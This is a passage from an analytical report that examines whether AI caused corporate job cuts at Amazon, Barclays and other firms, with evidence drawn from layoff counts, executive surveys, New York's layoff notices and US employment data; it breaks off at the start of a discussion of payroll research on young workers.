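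Jassy also had a reason unrelated to AI for wanting smaller teams. In the memo he recalled that when he joined Amazon in 1997, lean teams got a lot done without AI tools, and he asked staff to work out how to do more with "scrappier teams". Fortune (2025) thought Jassy probably saw parts of the company as resistant to AI and in need of a public nudge. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported him saying that AI agents now handled coding, analytics and research at Amazon. This claim about the present made the next announcement look like the start of what he had predicted.

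### The cut of 14,000 and two explanations in three days

On 28 October 2025 Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, told staff that the corporate workforce would shrink by about 14,000 roles. In her message, which Amazon also published, she said the cut continued work that Jassy had begun the year before to remove layers of management and reduce bureaucracy, and would shift resources to the company's "biggest bets".

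Galetti wrote that some people might ask why Amazon was cutting jobs when it was doing well. She answered that AI was letting companies innovate much faster than before, so Amazon needed fewer layers to keep moving quickly.

She argued that AI had sped up competition and that a company whose decisions pass through too many managers would fall behind. This argument would hold even if nobody at Amazon used AI, and she did not say that AI would do the work of the 14,000. But employees who remembered the June memo could easily take her message to mean that AI had taken the jobs.

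Two days later, an analyst asked Jassy about headcount on a call with investors. Jassy said the cut was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). "It's culture," he said, explaining that a company that grows as fast as Amazon had ends up with many more people and layers.

Most headlines reported Jassy's denial without the words "not right now, at least". His full statement was consistent with his memo, which was about the next few years, but it contradicted the impression that Amazon had begun to carry the memo out.

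Jassy's denial deserves some weight because Amazon had reasons to attribute the cut to AI. Ernie Tedeschi, a former chief economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Axios that companies are under a lot of pressure to tell investors and boards that they are adopting AI. Amazon also sells AI to other companies, and could have presented the cut as proof that its products save labour. However, the announcement had already set off fears of an AI "job apocalypse", and Jassy had nothing to gain by adding to them.

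### The cut of 16,000 in January 2026

The next cut was larger and would affect about 16,000 more roles. In a message published by Amazon (2026), Galetti said that many teams had finished reorganising in October but others "did not complete that work until now". She again wrote about layers, ownership and bureaucracy. She did not mention AI, and the closest she came was saying that the world was "changing faster than ever".

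Amazon announced this round in January 2026, though at least one later account puts it in May. Galetti presented the cut as the unfinished part of October's, which also fits the January date.

Some of the press attributed the cuts to AI. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, ran the headline "Amazon To Fire 16,000 People Globally, Replace Them With AI". Nothing in Galetti's message supports the claim that AI would replace these workers.

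Before the cuts, Amazon had about 1.5 million employees, including about 350,000 corporate employees, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company’s 14,000 Job Cuts*. The table compares every companywide or divisional round of cuts with those figures.

| Round | Jobs | Share of corporate staff | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 14,000 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
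| January 2026 | about 16,000 | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| October 2026 | fewer than 1,000 | under 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| December 2026 | fewer than 1,000 | under 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| All four | 30,000 to 32,000 | 8.6% to 9.1% | 2.0% to 2.1% |

The last two columns are easy to mix up. The 14,000 jobs were 4% of Amazon's office workforce and less than 1% of its whole workforce, but WYSU's *Amazon lays off thousands of corporate workers* (2025), a story from the American radio network NPR, called them about 4% of Amazon's workforce.

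The total of 30,000 also combines two different measures. Galetti described the 14,000 as a net reduction, after hiring in some areas. The 16,000 was the number of roles "impacted", and she said hiring would continue elsewhere. Amazon's office headcount may therefore have fallen by less than 30,000.

Not everyone in those roles had to leave. Amazon gave most of them 90 days to look for another job inside the company, and in October it told its recruiters to favour them. It offered the rest severance pay, help with finding work and health insurance. Fortune's profile *Beth Galetti* says she led Amazon through the layoffs of more than 30,000 people, but some people in those roles presumably found another post at Amazon, and neither message says how many.

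### Layers of managers and the hiring boom

Amazon's official explanation is plausible on arithmetic alone. A hypothetical company with 300,000 office employees who manage nobody, and six people under each manager, would need 50,000 managers for those employees, about 8,300 to manage the managers, and so on up to the top, or about 60,000 in all. With eight people under each manager, it would need only about 43,000. A company of roughly Amazon's size could thus remove about 17,000 posts by making its teams slightly larger, without any new software. Removing layers of management can therefore easily produce a cut as large as October's.

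AfroTech, citing Fortune, reported that the people who lost their jobs in October were largely middle managers. This supports Jassy's account, as does the fact that the campaign began in 2024, before he told staff that AI would reduce their numbers.

The later evidence fits less well with the explanation that Amazon was removing layers of management. Schlosser (2026), in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs*, cites an earlier count by the Seattle news site GeekWire of nearly 2,200 jobs lost in Washington state, where Amazon has its headquarters. More than half were in core product and engineering roles. Some of those people must have been managers, since software teams have managers too. But when Amazon cut another 121 jobs in the state in August, the 49 people affected at one building in Bellevue ranged from entry-level software engineers, who are not managers,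 to a vice president of legal affairs. Amazon may have been closing projects there, or it may have needed fewer people to write code.

Jassy also said that Amazon had grown too fast. It had about 650,000 employees at the start of 2019 and around 1.6 million after the pandemic hiring boom, according to Axios. Most of that growth was in warehouses and delivery, so the figures are of little use for estimating how many surplus office staff Amazon had.

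Axios also reports that Amazon laid off 10,000 corporate employees in 2022, about 3% of its corporate staff, which implies an office workforce of roughly 330,000. By mid-2025, Amazon had cut more than 27,000 jobs in all, according to Fortune, yet it had about 350,000 office staff. The 3% is rounded, so the comparison is rough, but Amazon seems to have replaced most or all of the office jobs it cut. The pandemic can explain why the company was too big in 2022, but Jassy was responsible for its hiring over the next three years.

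Amazon was already cutting office staff before generative AI came into wide use, so it would probably have made some cuts in 2025 and 2026 even without the technology.

### Whether AI was doing the work

The most striking evidence that it could comes from Jassy's April 2026 letter to shareholders. He described how Amazon rebuilt the engine of Bedrock, its service for running AI models. He wrote that such a project might normally take 40 people about a year, but six engineers did it in 76 days using Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool.

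Six people working for 76 days is about one and a quarter years of labour, compared with 40 years the old way. If all programming at Amazon had seen the same reduction in labour, the company would need about 3% of its programmers to do the same work.

Jassy described the six people on the project as "very skilled" and excited to start over. They could build a new engine, whereas most programmers maintain existing software through small changes. The figure of 40 people is an estimate for a project that never took place, and Kiro is a product that Amazon wants to sell. Jassy also did not say that anyone lost a job because of the project. It does show that a small, excellent team can now do some work that used to need a department, which would tempt executives to reconsider the size of other departments.

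*They come in with an energy and excitement* (Hale, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Amazon would take on 11,000 interns and junior staff that year, despite its office job cuts. In December 2025, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, called replacing young employees with AI "one of the dumbest ideas", according to Rogelberg in *AWS CEO says replacing young employees with AI*. He warned that "at some point the whole thing explodes on itself", because a company that hires no beginners eventually has no experienced staff.

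The 11,000 interns leave at the end of the summer, so they do not offset most of January's cut. Still, AI is supposed to be best at the simpler tasks usually given to beginners, and a company that had automated those tasks would have little reason to recruit so many of them. Amazon may also prefer cheaper junior staff with AI tools to expensive senior staff without them. In that case AI would have contributed to the cuts, but the work would have gone to other people.

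By autumn Amazon was changing what it expected of its remaining programmers. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) announced a revised job description for software engineers that stresses the outcome of their work over the tools they use. This change fits the word "reshaped", which some newspapers preferred in May.

AI coding tools had spread even to Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources. In August, Galetti (2026) described in *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years* how she had written 100,000 lines of code with AI. The line count is weak evidence that the code is good or that anyone uses it. If a head of human resources can make her own software, her department may ask less of its programmers, or it may gain software that nobody would have paid for before.

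In the same article she promoted a $2.5 billion fund to prepare at least 50 million people for the future of work, which is at most $50 each. That is more than 30 times as many people as Amazon employs, so the programme is more for the public than for the people whose jobs she cut.

### Paying for data centres

The expense of AI may also have led Amazon to cut jobs. Amazon expected to spend more than $120 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets in 2025, according to *Amazon Lays Off 14,000 Corporate Staff* (Shibu, 2025). *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that in April 2026 Jassy forecast about $200 billion for the year, most of it for AI infrastructure. By October the figure was $220 billion.

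The spending had already reduced Amazon's free cash flow, the money left from running the business after such investment. It fell from $38 billion to $11 billion in 2025 as purchases of property and equipment rose by $50.7 billion, according to *CEO Andy Jassy's 2025 Letter to Shareholders*, a summary on an investors' site. Operating profit still rose by 17% to $80 billion that year.

If an office job costs Amazon $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, which is a guess, cutting 30,000 of them would save $6 billion a year. That is less than 3% of what Amazon planned to spend in 2026, and the plan grew by more than three times that saving between April and October alone. The job cuts therefore could not pay for these data centres. But the saving would still matter to Amazon's finances, because it equals more than half of the company's 2025 free cash flow.

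In a podcast with the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz in October 2026, Jassy said that spending $220 billion still left a good deal of demand unmet and that the year's computing capacity had sold out, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026). He admitted that fast growth puts pressure on free cash flow at first, because Amazon pays for a data centre about two years before it can use it. Money saved by removing a layer of managers could go towards the capacity that customers are waiting for.

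However, Jassy said that the October cut was not really financially driven. Galetti's message of the same week is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of his statement, since she said one purpose of the cut was "shifting resources" to the biggest bets, though she may have meant people more than money. In July 2026 Amazon also laid off staff in its artificial general intelligence unit, which develops its own AI, and said that it wanted to focus on what mattered most to customers (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon lays off staff in artificial general intelligence unit*). Amazon was choosing between projects, as Galetti had said it would, and had hardly replaced these staff with the software they were building.

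The financial motive is probably real, but it cannot fully explain the cuts. Amazon was already removing layers of management before its spending rose this high, and a company that mainly needed cash would have freed up more by delaying one data centre.

### The smaller rounds of October and December 2026

In January Galetti wrote that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan", though each team would continue to make adjustments. Amazon has kept to that only in the sense that its later rounds of cuts were small.

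The October round of cuts came in the same week as one of Amazon's big sales. *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that it covered fewer than 1,000 office jobs in the United States, India and the United Kingdom, mainly in the division that runs the shopping website. *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the affected teams included customer service, support for independent sellers who use the site, and retail engineering.

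Replacement by AI is most plausible for these cuts. In his 2025 memo, Jassy cited a rebuilt customer service chatbot and AI tools that nearly half a million sellers were using to write product pages. Sellers who can get this help from software need a support team less. But Amazon has not published how much work the tools took over, and the affected employees may have been planning and managing these services rather than answering questions themselves. Commonwealth Bank's voice bot also took over some work, but the bank found that it still needed the 45 employees.

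Two weeks after that round of cuts, on the podcast, Jassy repeated the story of the six engineers and said that the number of people in traditional jobs at large companies was bound to keep falling, according to 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026). He had made the same forecast in June 2025 and now added an example. He was speaking of large companies in general and did not connect the forecast with those cuts.

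According to *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026), Amazon cut fewer than 1,000 more office jobs on 1 December, in books, Kindle, human resources and Amazon Business, which sells to other companies. *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) put the losses across retail and human resources in the hundreds. Human resources would have had less to do in any case, with 30,000 fewer office jobs to fill and manage.

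Brad Glasser, an Amazon spokesman, gave a generic reason for the changes, saying the company had adjusted parts of its teams because it believed "this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities".

*Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) presented Amazon's statement as a denial that AI was the reason for the cuts, but the statement it quoted does not mention AI. *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (EconoTimes, 2026) more carefully reported that Amazon had not said AI directly caused the cuts. Amazon did not give AI as a reason, but it did not rule AI out either. Jassy's denial in October 2025 applied only to the 14,000 jobs he had been asked about.

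Grace L. also wrote that the December cuts belonged to a round Amazon had already announced, which seems to be a mix-up. KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026) shows that the spokesperson's remark concerned 95 jobs in Washington state that Amazon had listed in an official notice in November. According to Bishop's *Filing* (2026), those 95 were part of the October round, so adding them to the total would count them twice.

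### How far "replaced by AI" fits

Amazon forecast in 2025 that AI would reduce its office staff, and then made two large cuts. Jassy said one was not driven by AI, and Galetti explained the other without mentioning AI. In May 2026 Reuters nevertheless included Amazon among the companies that had announced AI was replacing some of their jobs. The forecast made it reasonable to guess that AI was behind the cuts, but Amazon had not said so.

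The guess is probably partly right. Amazon's wish to have fewer layers of management and spend money elsewhere explains the 30,000 job cuts better than software does, because it was already removing managers in 2024 and many of the people who left in October 2025 were managers. AI was the reason to cut layers quickly and the thing Amazon wanted to spend the money on, but neither motive requires software that can do a manager's job.

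Direct replacement by AI is more likely for programmers, customer service and seller support, and more so in late 2026 than in 2025, because the tools have improved and Amazon's engineers use them routinely. It could account for a few hundred of the 30,000 jobs or several thousand, but any figure is a guess, and Amazon's two messages to staff don't help narrow the range.

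## How to tell whether AI caused a job cut

Amazon gave employees and investors different reasons for the same job cut, so a company's own explanation may not settle whether AI was responsible. A more useful approach is to estimate how many of the jobs the company would have cut at that date without AI, and attribute the rest to AI. This is difficult because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the technology.

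The number of job losses caused by AI can depend on the end date of the count, because AI may only bring a cut forward. Suppose a bank cuts 100 payments jobs in 2026. Without AI, it would have cut 60 of them that year, because customers were making fewer payments, and the other 40 by 2028. AI then caused 40 of the job losses in 2026 but did not change the total by 2028.

Causes can also depend on each other. A bank may want to save money but keep its staff until it has software that can do their work. Another may have the software but dismiss nobody until investors demand higher profits. If a cut needed both the software and the pressure from investors, the whole cut would have been avoided without either one, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage was due to AI and what percentage to cost-cutting.

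Some of AI's effect never appears in an announcement, because a company may use software instead of hiring.

### Why companies overstate or understate AI's part

AI-washing is tempting because crediting AI for a job cut makes a company look ahead of its competitors. If executives say they hired too many people, they admit a mistake, and if they say customers are buying less, they warn investors about future profits. Standard Chartered's shares rose on the day it announced its cut, though investors may have been responding to its new profit targets.

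A company can also overstate AI's role by mistake. Managers may believe that software has made some employees redundant and then find that they still need those employees, as Commonwealth Bank apparently did with its voice bot.

Other companies have reasons not to mention AI when they cut jobs. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs the software company Onwards HR, told Bloomberg there was "real reputational risk" in explicitly attributing a layoff to AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Employees who expect software to replace them may leave early or refuse to help introduce it. Unions may campaign against the cuts, and a regulator may ask whether AI is a pretext, as Hong Kong's did with Standard Chartered.

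A company may therefore stress AI to shareholders and avoid the subject with its staff or a government department, so it is important to know whom it was addressing when it gave its reason for a job cut.

### The Challenger count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed employees find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. From January to September 2026, employers cited AI for 120,136 of the 573,195 cuts they announced, about 21% and more than for any other reason, according to Mawson (2026), in *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs*.

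The monthly figures vary widely. The table takes the July totals from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), the September totals from Mawson, and the later overall totals from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The November AI figures come from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Subtraction gives the AI figures for August and October.

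| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts citing AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

A few large announcements can explain the ninefold jump in job cuts attributed to AI between October and November. AI's ability to replace people did not grow that much in a month. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and CFi.CN reports that it plans to do this through automation. Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012, so this one plan may account for much of the increase. Challenger counts such plans when companies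 announce them, even if the jobs are due to go over several years.

Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the companies citing AI in November were "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), reprinted from The Hill. AI use may be spreading to new industries, or more industries may be giving AI as the reason for job cuts.

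AI's share of the cuts has also risen because other cuts have fallen. Employers announced 41% fewer cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier. More than half of that decrease came from government, where cuts fell by 92%. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would have been 12% of it instead of 21%. Employers still attributed 160% more cuts to AI than a year earlier, but the count does not establish whether AI is replacing more people or has become a more acceptable reason to give.

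Human Resources Director notes that the count does not independently measure what drove each cut. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, told the magazine that there are stories of AI replacing workers en masse but "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Announced cuts may also take a long time to happen, or never happen. In the week that Challenger published its November total, first-time claims for US unemployment benefits were 181,000, their lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026).

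The website Layoffs.fyi also counts AI layoffs, but uses a wider definition. It includes cuts that replace people with AI, cuts that free up money for AI investment, and cuts at companies whose markets AI has disrupted. Mawson reports that by October it listed 93,217 affected technology employees across 116 events, but this total is not the number of people replaced by AI.

### New York's layoff notices

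Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers filing notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and then to name the technology. New York was the first US state to require this, according to Gutstein and Uddin's *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). The rule covers companies with at least 50 employees when they lay off 25 workers or a third of the workforce at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025).

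National Law Review reported that, a little over a year after the change, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box.

This is surprising given the Challenger figures, which show that US employers cited AI for about 4.5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025. At that rate, about seven of the New York companies would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough, because 4.5% is a share of jobs rather than companies, and New York's employers may differ from the rest. But ticking the box means only that technology contributed to the layoffs, which is a much weaker claim than that it caused them, so one would expect at least a few companies to tick it.

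Some employers may not want to admit on an official document that AI replaced workers. *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* points out that the boxes are empty even though many companies have celebrated handing customer service, sales and accounting tasks to AI. It adds that a company risks its reputation if it says it is replacing people with software.

Employers may also leave the box blank without meaning to hide anything. A company can take years to reorganise its work around a new technology, and by the time it dismisses anyone, the managers who fill in the form may think of the cut as a reorganisation. Employers must file the notice 90 days before a mass layoff, when they may not know how much of the work the software will do. The notices also miss companies that shrink because they don't replace people who leave. The empty boxes are therefore good evidence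 that employers avoid naming AI on the form, but they do little to show that nobody in New York lost a job because of AI.

### Surveys of executives

Surveys can ask executives to estimate AI's effect without publishing the answers under their companies' names. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from 734 finance executives at American companies to estimate that AI would reduce US employment by 501,836 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4% of the workforce. The researchers collected about 600 of the answers between 11 November and 16 December 2025 and added others up to January 2026, according to Duke University's *CFO Survey AI Dashboard*. The estimate is therefore a forecast from around the start of 2026 and does not count actual job losses that year.

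The executives chose from a list of ranges for how AI would change their company's total employment, such as a decrease of 1% to 5%, and the researchers used the middle of each range. A company with 20,000 employees that expected to lose 1%, or 200 people, would count as losing 3%, or 600. A company that expected to lose 0.5% would probably choose "little to no change" and count as losing nobody. The researchers then weighted the answers by industry and company size and applied them to official employment figures.

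The 95% confidence interval runs from about 262,000 to 741,000 jobs. It accounts only for the limited size of the sample, so bad forecasts would add to the uncertainty. About three-quarters of the expected losses are in finance and high-skill services. Finance accounts for about 111,000, with an interval of 74,000 to 148,000. The intervals for manufacturing and construction, and for low-skill services, include zero, so the survey does not establish that AI will reduce employment in those sectors.

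The estimate is also a net figure, so jobs created at one company offset jobs lost at another. Large companies expected AI to reduce their staff by an average of 0.7%, while small ones expected to add people because of it. The total of 502,000 includes posts that companies leave empty when someone resigns, so it is not a count of layoffs.

In *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, Angelo (2026) compared an earlier version of the estimate with the 55,000 cuts that Challenger had linked to AI in 2025. But Challenger counts only cuts that employers announce and publicly attribute to AI, while the survey estimates the net change in jobs at all private companies. By November, Challenger's 2026 count was about 2.6 times the previous year's. Angelo also wrote that 44% of the finance chiefs planned AI-related job cuts. In the paper, 44% described roles or responsibilities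 that AI would replace, and a company can replace a responsibility without dismissing anyone.

John Graham, one of the researchers, told Angelo that the result was "not the doomsday job scenario" in the headlines. He would not rule out larger losses two or more years ahead.

In their answers, the executives mentioned AI replacing office and administrative support work about twice as often as improving it. For computer jobs, they mentioned improvement about 1.7 times as often as replacement. Employers may still need fewer programmers if each one works faster.

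Finance chiefs know their companies' plans, but like outsiders, they cannot observe what would have happened without AI. Baslandze and colleagues found that these executives reported larger productivity gains than the changes in revenue and employment implied. The researchers think the revenue gains will probably come later. If the executives are instead too optimistic about AI, they may also have overestimated how many employees it would let them do without.

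In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the following year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change, according to Mawson. The respondents may have differed between the two years, and a company that cut staff later than planned would be counted the same as one that never did. Still, the share of executives who expect a reduction in the next year has risen to 39%.

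### Comparing what companies claim with what they do

To test for AI-washing, a researcher would have to compare companies' claims with their behaviour. A company that has replaced people with software should be using more AI than similar companies and should have stopped advertising the jobs. It should also not be hiring for the same work in another country or bringing people back a few months later. Commonwealth Bank's union did a simple version of this check when it matched Indian job advertisements with the titles of jobs the bank had just cut in Australia.

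In a survey of executives at many companies, Baslandze and colleagues found that companies that invested more in AI were more likely to reduce the share of their staff in routine clerical work. Companies whose executives named more occupations that AI would replace also expected larger falls in employment, by 0.43 percentage points for each extra occupation. These results are what we would expect if the claims were sincere, but the same executive answered both questions, and someone who believes in AI might answer consistently and still be wrong. The survey also covers companies in general, so it does not test the claims of those that publicly blamed AI for layoffs.

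As a quicker check, Human Resources Director suggests asking whether a plan specifies the work it will change. If it doesn't, it looks much like ordinary cost-cutting. This is a sensible way to find weak claims, but passing the check does not prove that a claim is strong, since Commonwealth Bank's claim about its voice bot would have passed.

### Barclays as an example

Barclays gave more detail than most companies when it announced roughly 5,000 job cuts on 22 October 2026. The cuts are part of its 2026 restructuring programme. Of these jobs, 1,000 went in the first half of the year and the rest are due to go by the end of it, according to IBTimes UK's *Barclays CEO Calls AI 'The Icing on the Cake'* (2026).

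The press drew different conclusions. Collins's headline, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs while handing work over to AI* (2026), suggested that AI was taking over all 5,000 jobs. Euronews' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI* (2026) linked the cuts to AI more loosely, and EconoTimes' *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive* (2026) emphasized cost savings.

The case that AI caused job cuts is strongest for software developers, because Anna Cross, the finance director, named them specifically and explained how AI had reduced the need for them. She said that around 60% of the restructuring actions related to support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive".

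Cross did not say how many developers would go. Cameron (2026) wrote in *AI is coming for bankers* that 60% of the cuts would concern support functions, but an action may affect one job or several hundred. Even if the percentage did apply to jobs, it would mean 3,000 jobs, only some of them held by developers. Barclays is also modernising its systems, which temporarily requires a lot of programming, and some developers may be leaving because their part of that work is finished.

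Barclays' call centres are a harder case. Calls fell by 10% over the year, which Cross attributed to better technology for customers. Commonwealth Bank's union had wanted this kind of figure during the voice bot dispute. If calls fall by 10% and each employee also handles 5% more of them (an invented figure), the bank needs about 14% fewer people to answer the phones. But technology for customers need not involve AI. A banking app that lets people block a lost card also reduces calls, and banks had such apps before ChatGPT. Barclays would have to say which tools replaced the calls before anyone could attribute any job cuts to AI.

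Barclays also has about 10% fewer employees per branch than a year ago, which Cross attributed to changes in how the bank staffs its branches. By that explanation, the reductions count as cost-cutting, unless AI made the staffing changes possible.

Barclays' chief executive, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, said that the bank would use AI at scale but that "AI is the icing on the cake, not the cake". He described the main change as a broader overhaul with standardised data, newer systems and simpler processes. The expected savings fit his account. Barclays expects the programme to save more than £1.1 billion in 2027, or more than £220,000 for each of the 5,000 jobs. Few bank employees cost that much, so a good part of the savings probably comes from something other than wages.

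Weak business probably didn't cause the cuts, because the bank's third-quarter income rose by 3% and its profit before tax by 12%. Barclays said it aimed to "structurally reduce the cost base to generate capacity for investment", according to The News International's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (2026). A bank could have that aim with or without AI.

Sharon Graham, general secretary of the trade union Unite, accused Barclays of using AI as an "excuse to discard its loyal and long-suffering workforce". Her accusation fits poorly with Venkatakrishnan's remark, because a bank looking for an excuse would hardly describe AI as the icing. Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, told Cameron that the announcement showed AI was starting to influence employment decisions in banking, but that it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI.

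Maple's view is the best supported. AI probably accounts for some of the developer job cuts and perhaps some of those in the call centres. It is unlikely to account for most of the 5,000, given the changes in branches and the wider overhaul, but Barclays has not published enough information to estimate AI's share.

### What a company would have to publish

A hypothetical case shows which facts would establish whether AI caused a job cut. A British bank announces that AI has allowed it to cut a team from 500 people to 350. The team used to handle 10,000 cases a week, or 20 per person.

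A year later the bank handles 9,000 cases a week, which would have taken 450 people under the old methods. Fewer cases therefore explain 50 of the 150 lost jobs. The bank has also hired 60 people in India to do the same work, so 410 people now do what would have taken 450. Offshoring explains another 60 of the lost jobs, and software or better procedures explain at most 40. If the bank then finds it is short of staff and rehires 25 people, software or better procedures explain at most 15 job losses, a tenth of the number first announced.

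To make this calculation, outsiders would need to know the volume of work before and after the cut, and how many people did it in all locations, including contractors and suppliers' staff. They would also need to know whether the company later advertised vacancies or rehired people for the same work, because a cut that the company soon reverses was not a lasting replacement.

To separate the effect of AI from that of better procedures, the company would have to list the tasks it had automated, the software it used for each, the date it started using it and the share of cases the software completed without human help. If the company cut the jobs before it started using the software, AI was not yet doing the work. Error rates and waiting times also matter, because a company can always shrink a team if customers accept worse service.

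The most convincing evidence would come from introducing the software in stages. If a bank gave it to one call centre in January and to a similar one in July, it could compare their staffing in the months between. Both would face the same economy and the same pressure to save money, so the difference in staffing would be a fair estimate of the software's effect.

Commonwealth Bank and Standard Chartered have split their work into tasks or processes to decide what to automate, so they probably hold much of this information. They have a reason to keep it private, because publishing it would also show how much work they had moved abroad and where their forecasts had been wrong. A regulator or a parliamentary committee could ask for the figures for one team at a time, starting with any team whose jobs a company says AI has replaced.

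## What employment data say about Altman's claim

Job cuts at four companies cannot show whether Sam Altman is right that AI is unlikely to cause a "jobs apocalypse". Other employers may be growing and may hire the people who lose their jobs. Even cuts that had little to do with AI do not confirm his claim. Reuters named companies that had made news by cutting jobs, so its list leaves out companies that hired because AI helped them grow and companies that quietly stopped recruiting.

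National figures avoid this problem, but they show how many people have jobs without showing why. The most detailed evidence from 2026 is American.

### The four companies and one month of layoffs

The table adds up the cuts the four companies announced in 2025 and 2026, whatever reason they gave. It leaves out the 45 posts that Commonwealth Bank decided to keep.

| Company | What the count covers | Jobs |
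|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Four rounds, October 2025 to December 2026 | 30,000 to 32,000 |
| Standard Chartered | 15% of about 51,000 support staff by 2030 | about 7,650 |
| Commonwealth Bank | Rounds of 2025 and 2026, which may overlap | at most about 1,500 |
| HSBC | A savings target in dollars, with no number of jobs | none |
| Total | | about 40,000 |

If HSBC carries out the 20,000 cuts that Bloomberg's unnamed sources described, the total will be about 60,000. HSBC's headcount has already fallen by about 5,100 since the end of 2024, but adding that decline could count the same jobs twice.

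American employers laid off or discharged 1.567 million people in October 2026, according to Carter (2026), in *Job Market*. The 40,000 jobs are 2.6% of that total, or about 19 hours of layoffs at that rate, and even 60,000 would be only a little over a day's worth.

This comparison overstates the four companies' cuts because the cuts are spread over several years and many countries. But it also understates them, because most of the 1.567 million layoffs are normal turnover in a large economy where other employers are hiring, whereas the four companies mostly do not intend to refill the posts they cut.

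Monthly layoff figures would not clearly show even a catastrophic loss of jobs to AI. In September 2026 Anthropic described three levels of AI disruption to American jobs. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) gave the headline figure of one job in five within four years, presumably for the most severe level. The United States has about 32 million white-collar jobs by one count, so a fifth is 6.4 million, or about 133,000 a month over four years. Even if all those people were laid off, monthly layoffs would rise by less than a tenth. Total employment is a better test because it would show the cumulative loss.

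So far that number has grown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported the increase over a year in *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*. The government later cut its figures for September and October by 78,000, which leaves a gain of about 807,000. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employment fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. This was a small loss in a single month, and government accounted for all of it. Private employers added 6,000 jobs. Manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI, so the technology is also creating some work.

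The unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November, partly because the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) shrank by about 178,000. It had shrunk by a million over the year. The rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, whether they retired or gave up, so AI could reduce employment without raising the rate much.

Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, nevertheless called the November report "awesomely strong". He argued that the economy cannot create many jobs when nearly everyone who wants one has one. But when workers are scarce, employers normally have to raise wages, and hourly wages rose only 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%.

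### Fewer hires without more layoffs

Employment at a company or across an economy can fall without any dismissals if employers don't replace everyone who leaves. In September 2026, American employers hired 5.4 million people while 5.3 million left their jobs, according to Newsroom America. Of those who left, 3.4 million quit and 1.6 million were laid off. If employers had hired 2% fewer people, or 108,000, employment would have stopped growing without any additional layoffs.

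Layoffs are very low. In October employers laid off 1% of their workers, near the lowest rate on record, and made new hires equal to 3.4% of their workforce, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). New claims for unemployment benefits had by then stayed below 200,000 a week for a stretch that *Labor Department marks low layoffs milestone* (Brown, 2026) describes as rare in modern history. These figures are strong evidence against mass dismissals. But low layoffs don't help people leaving university, who need employers to be hiring.

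### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns these newcomers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks, and compared people of the same age in different groups.

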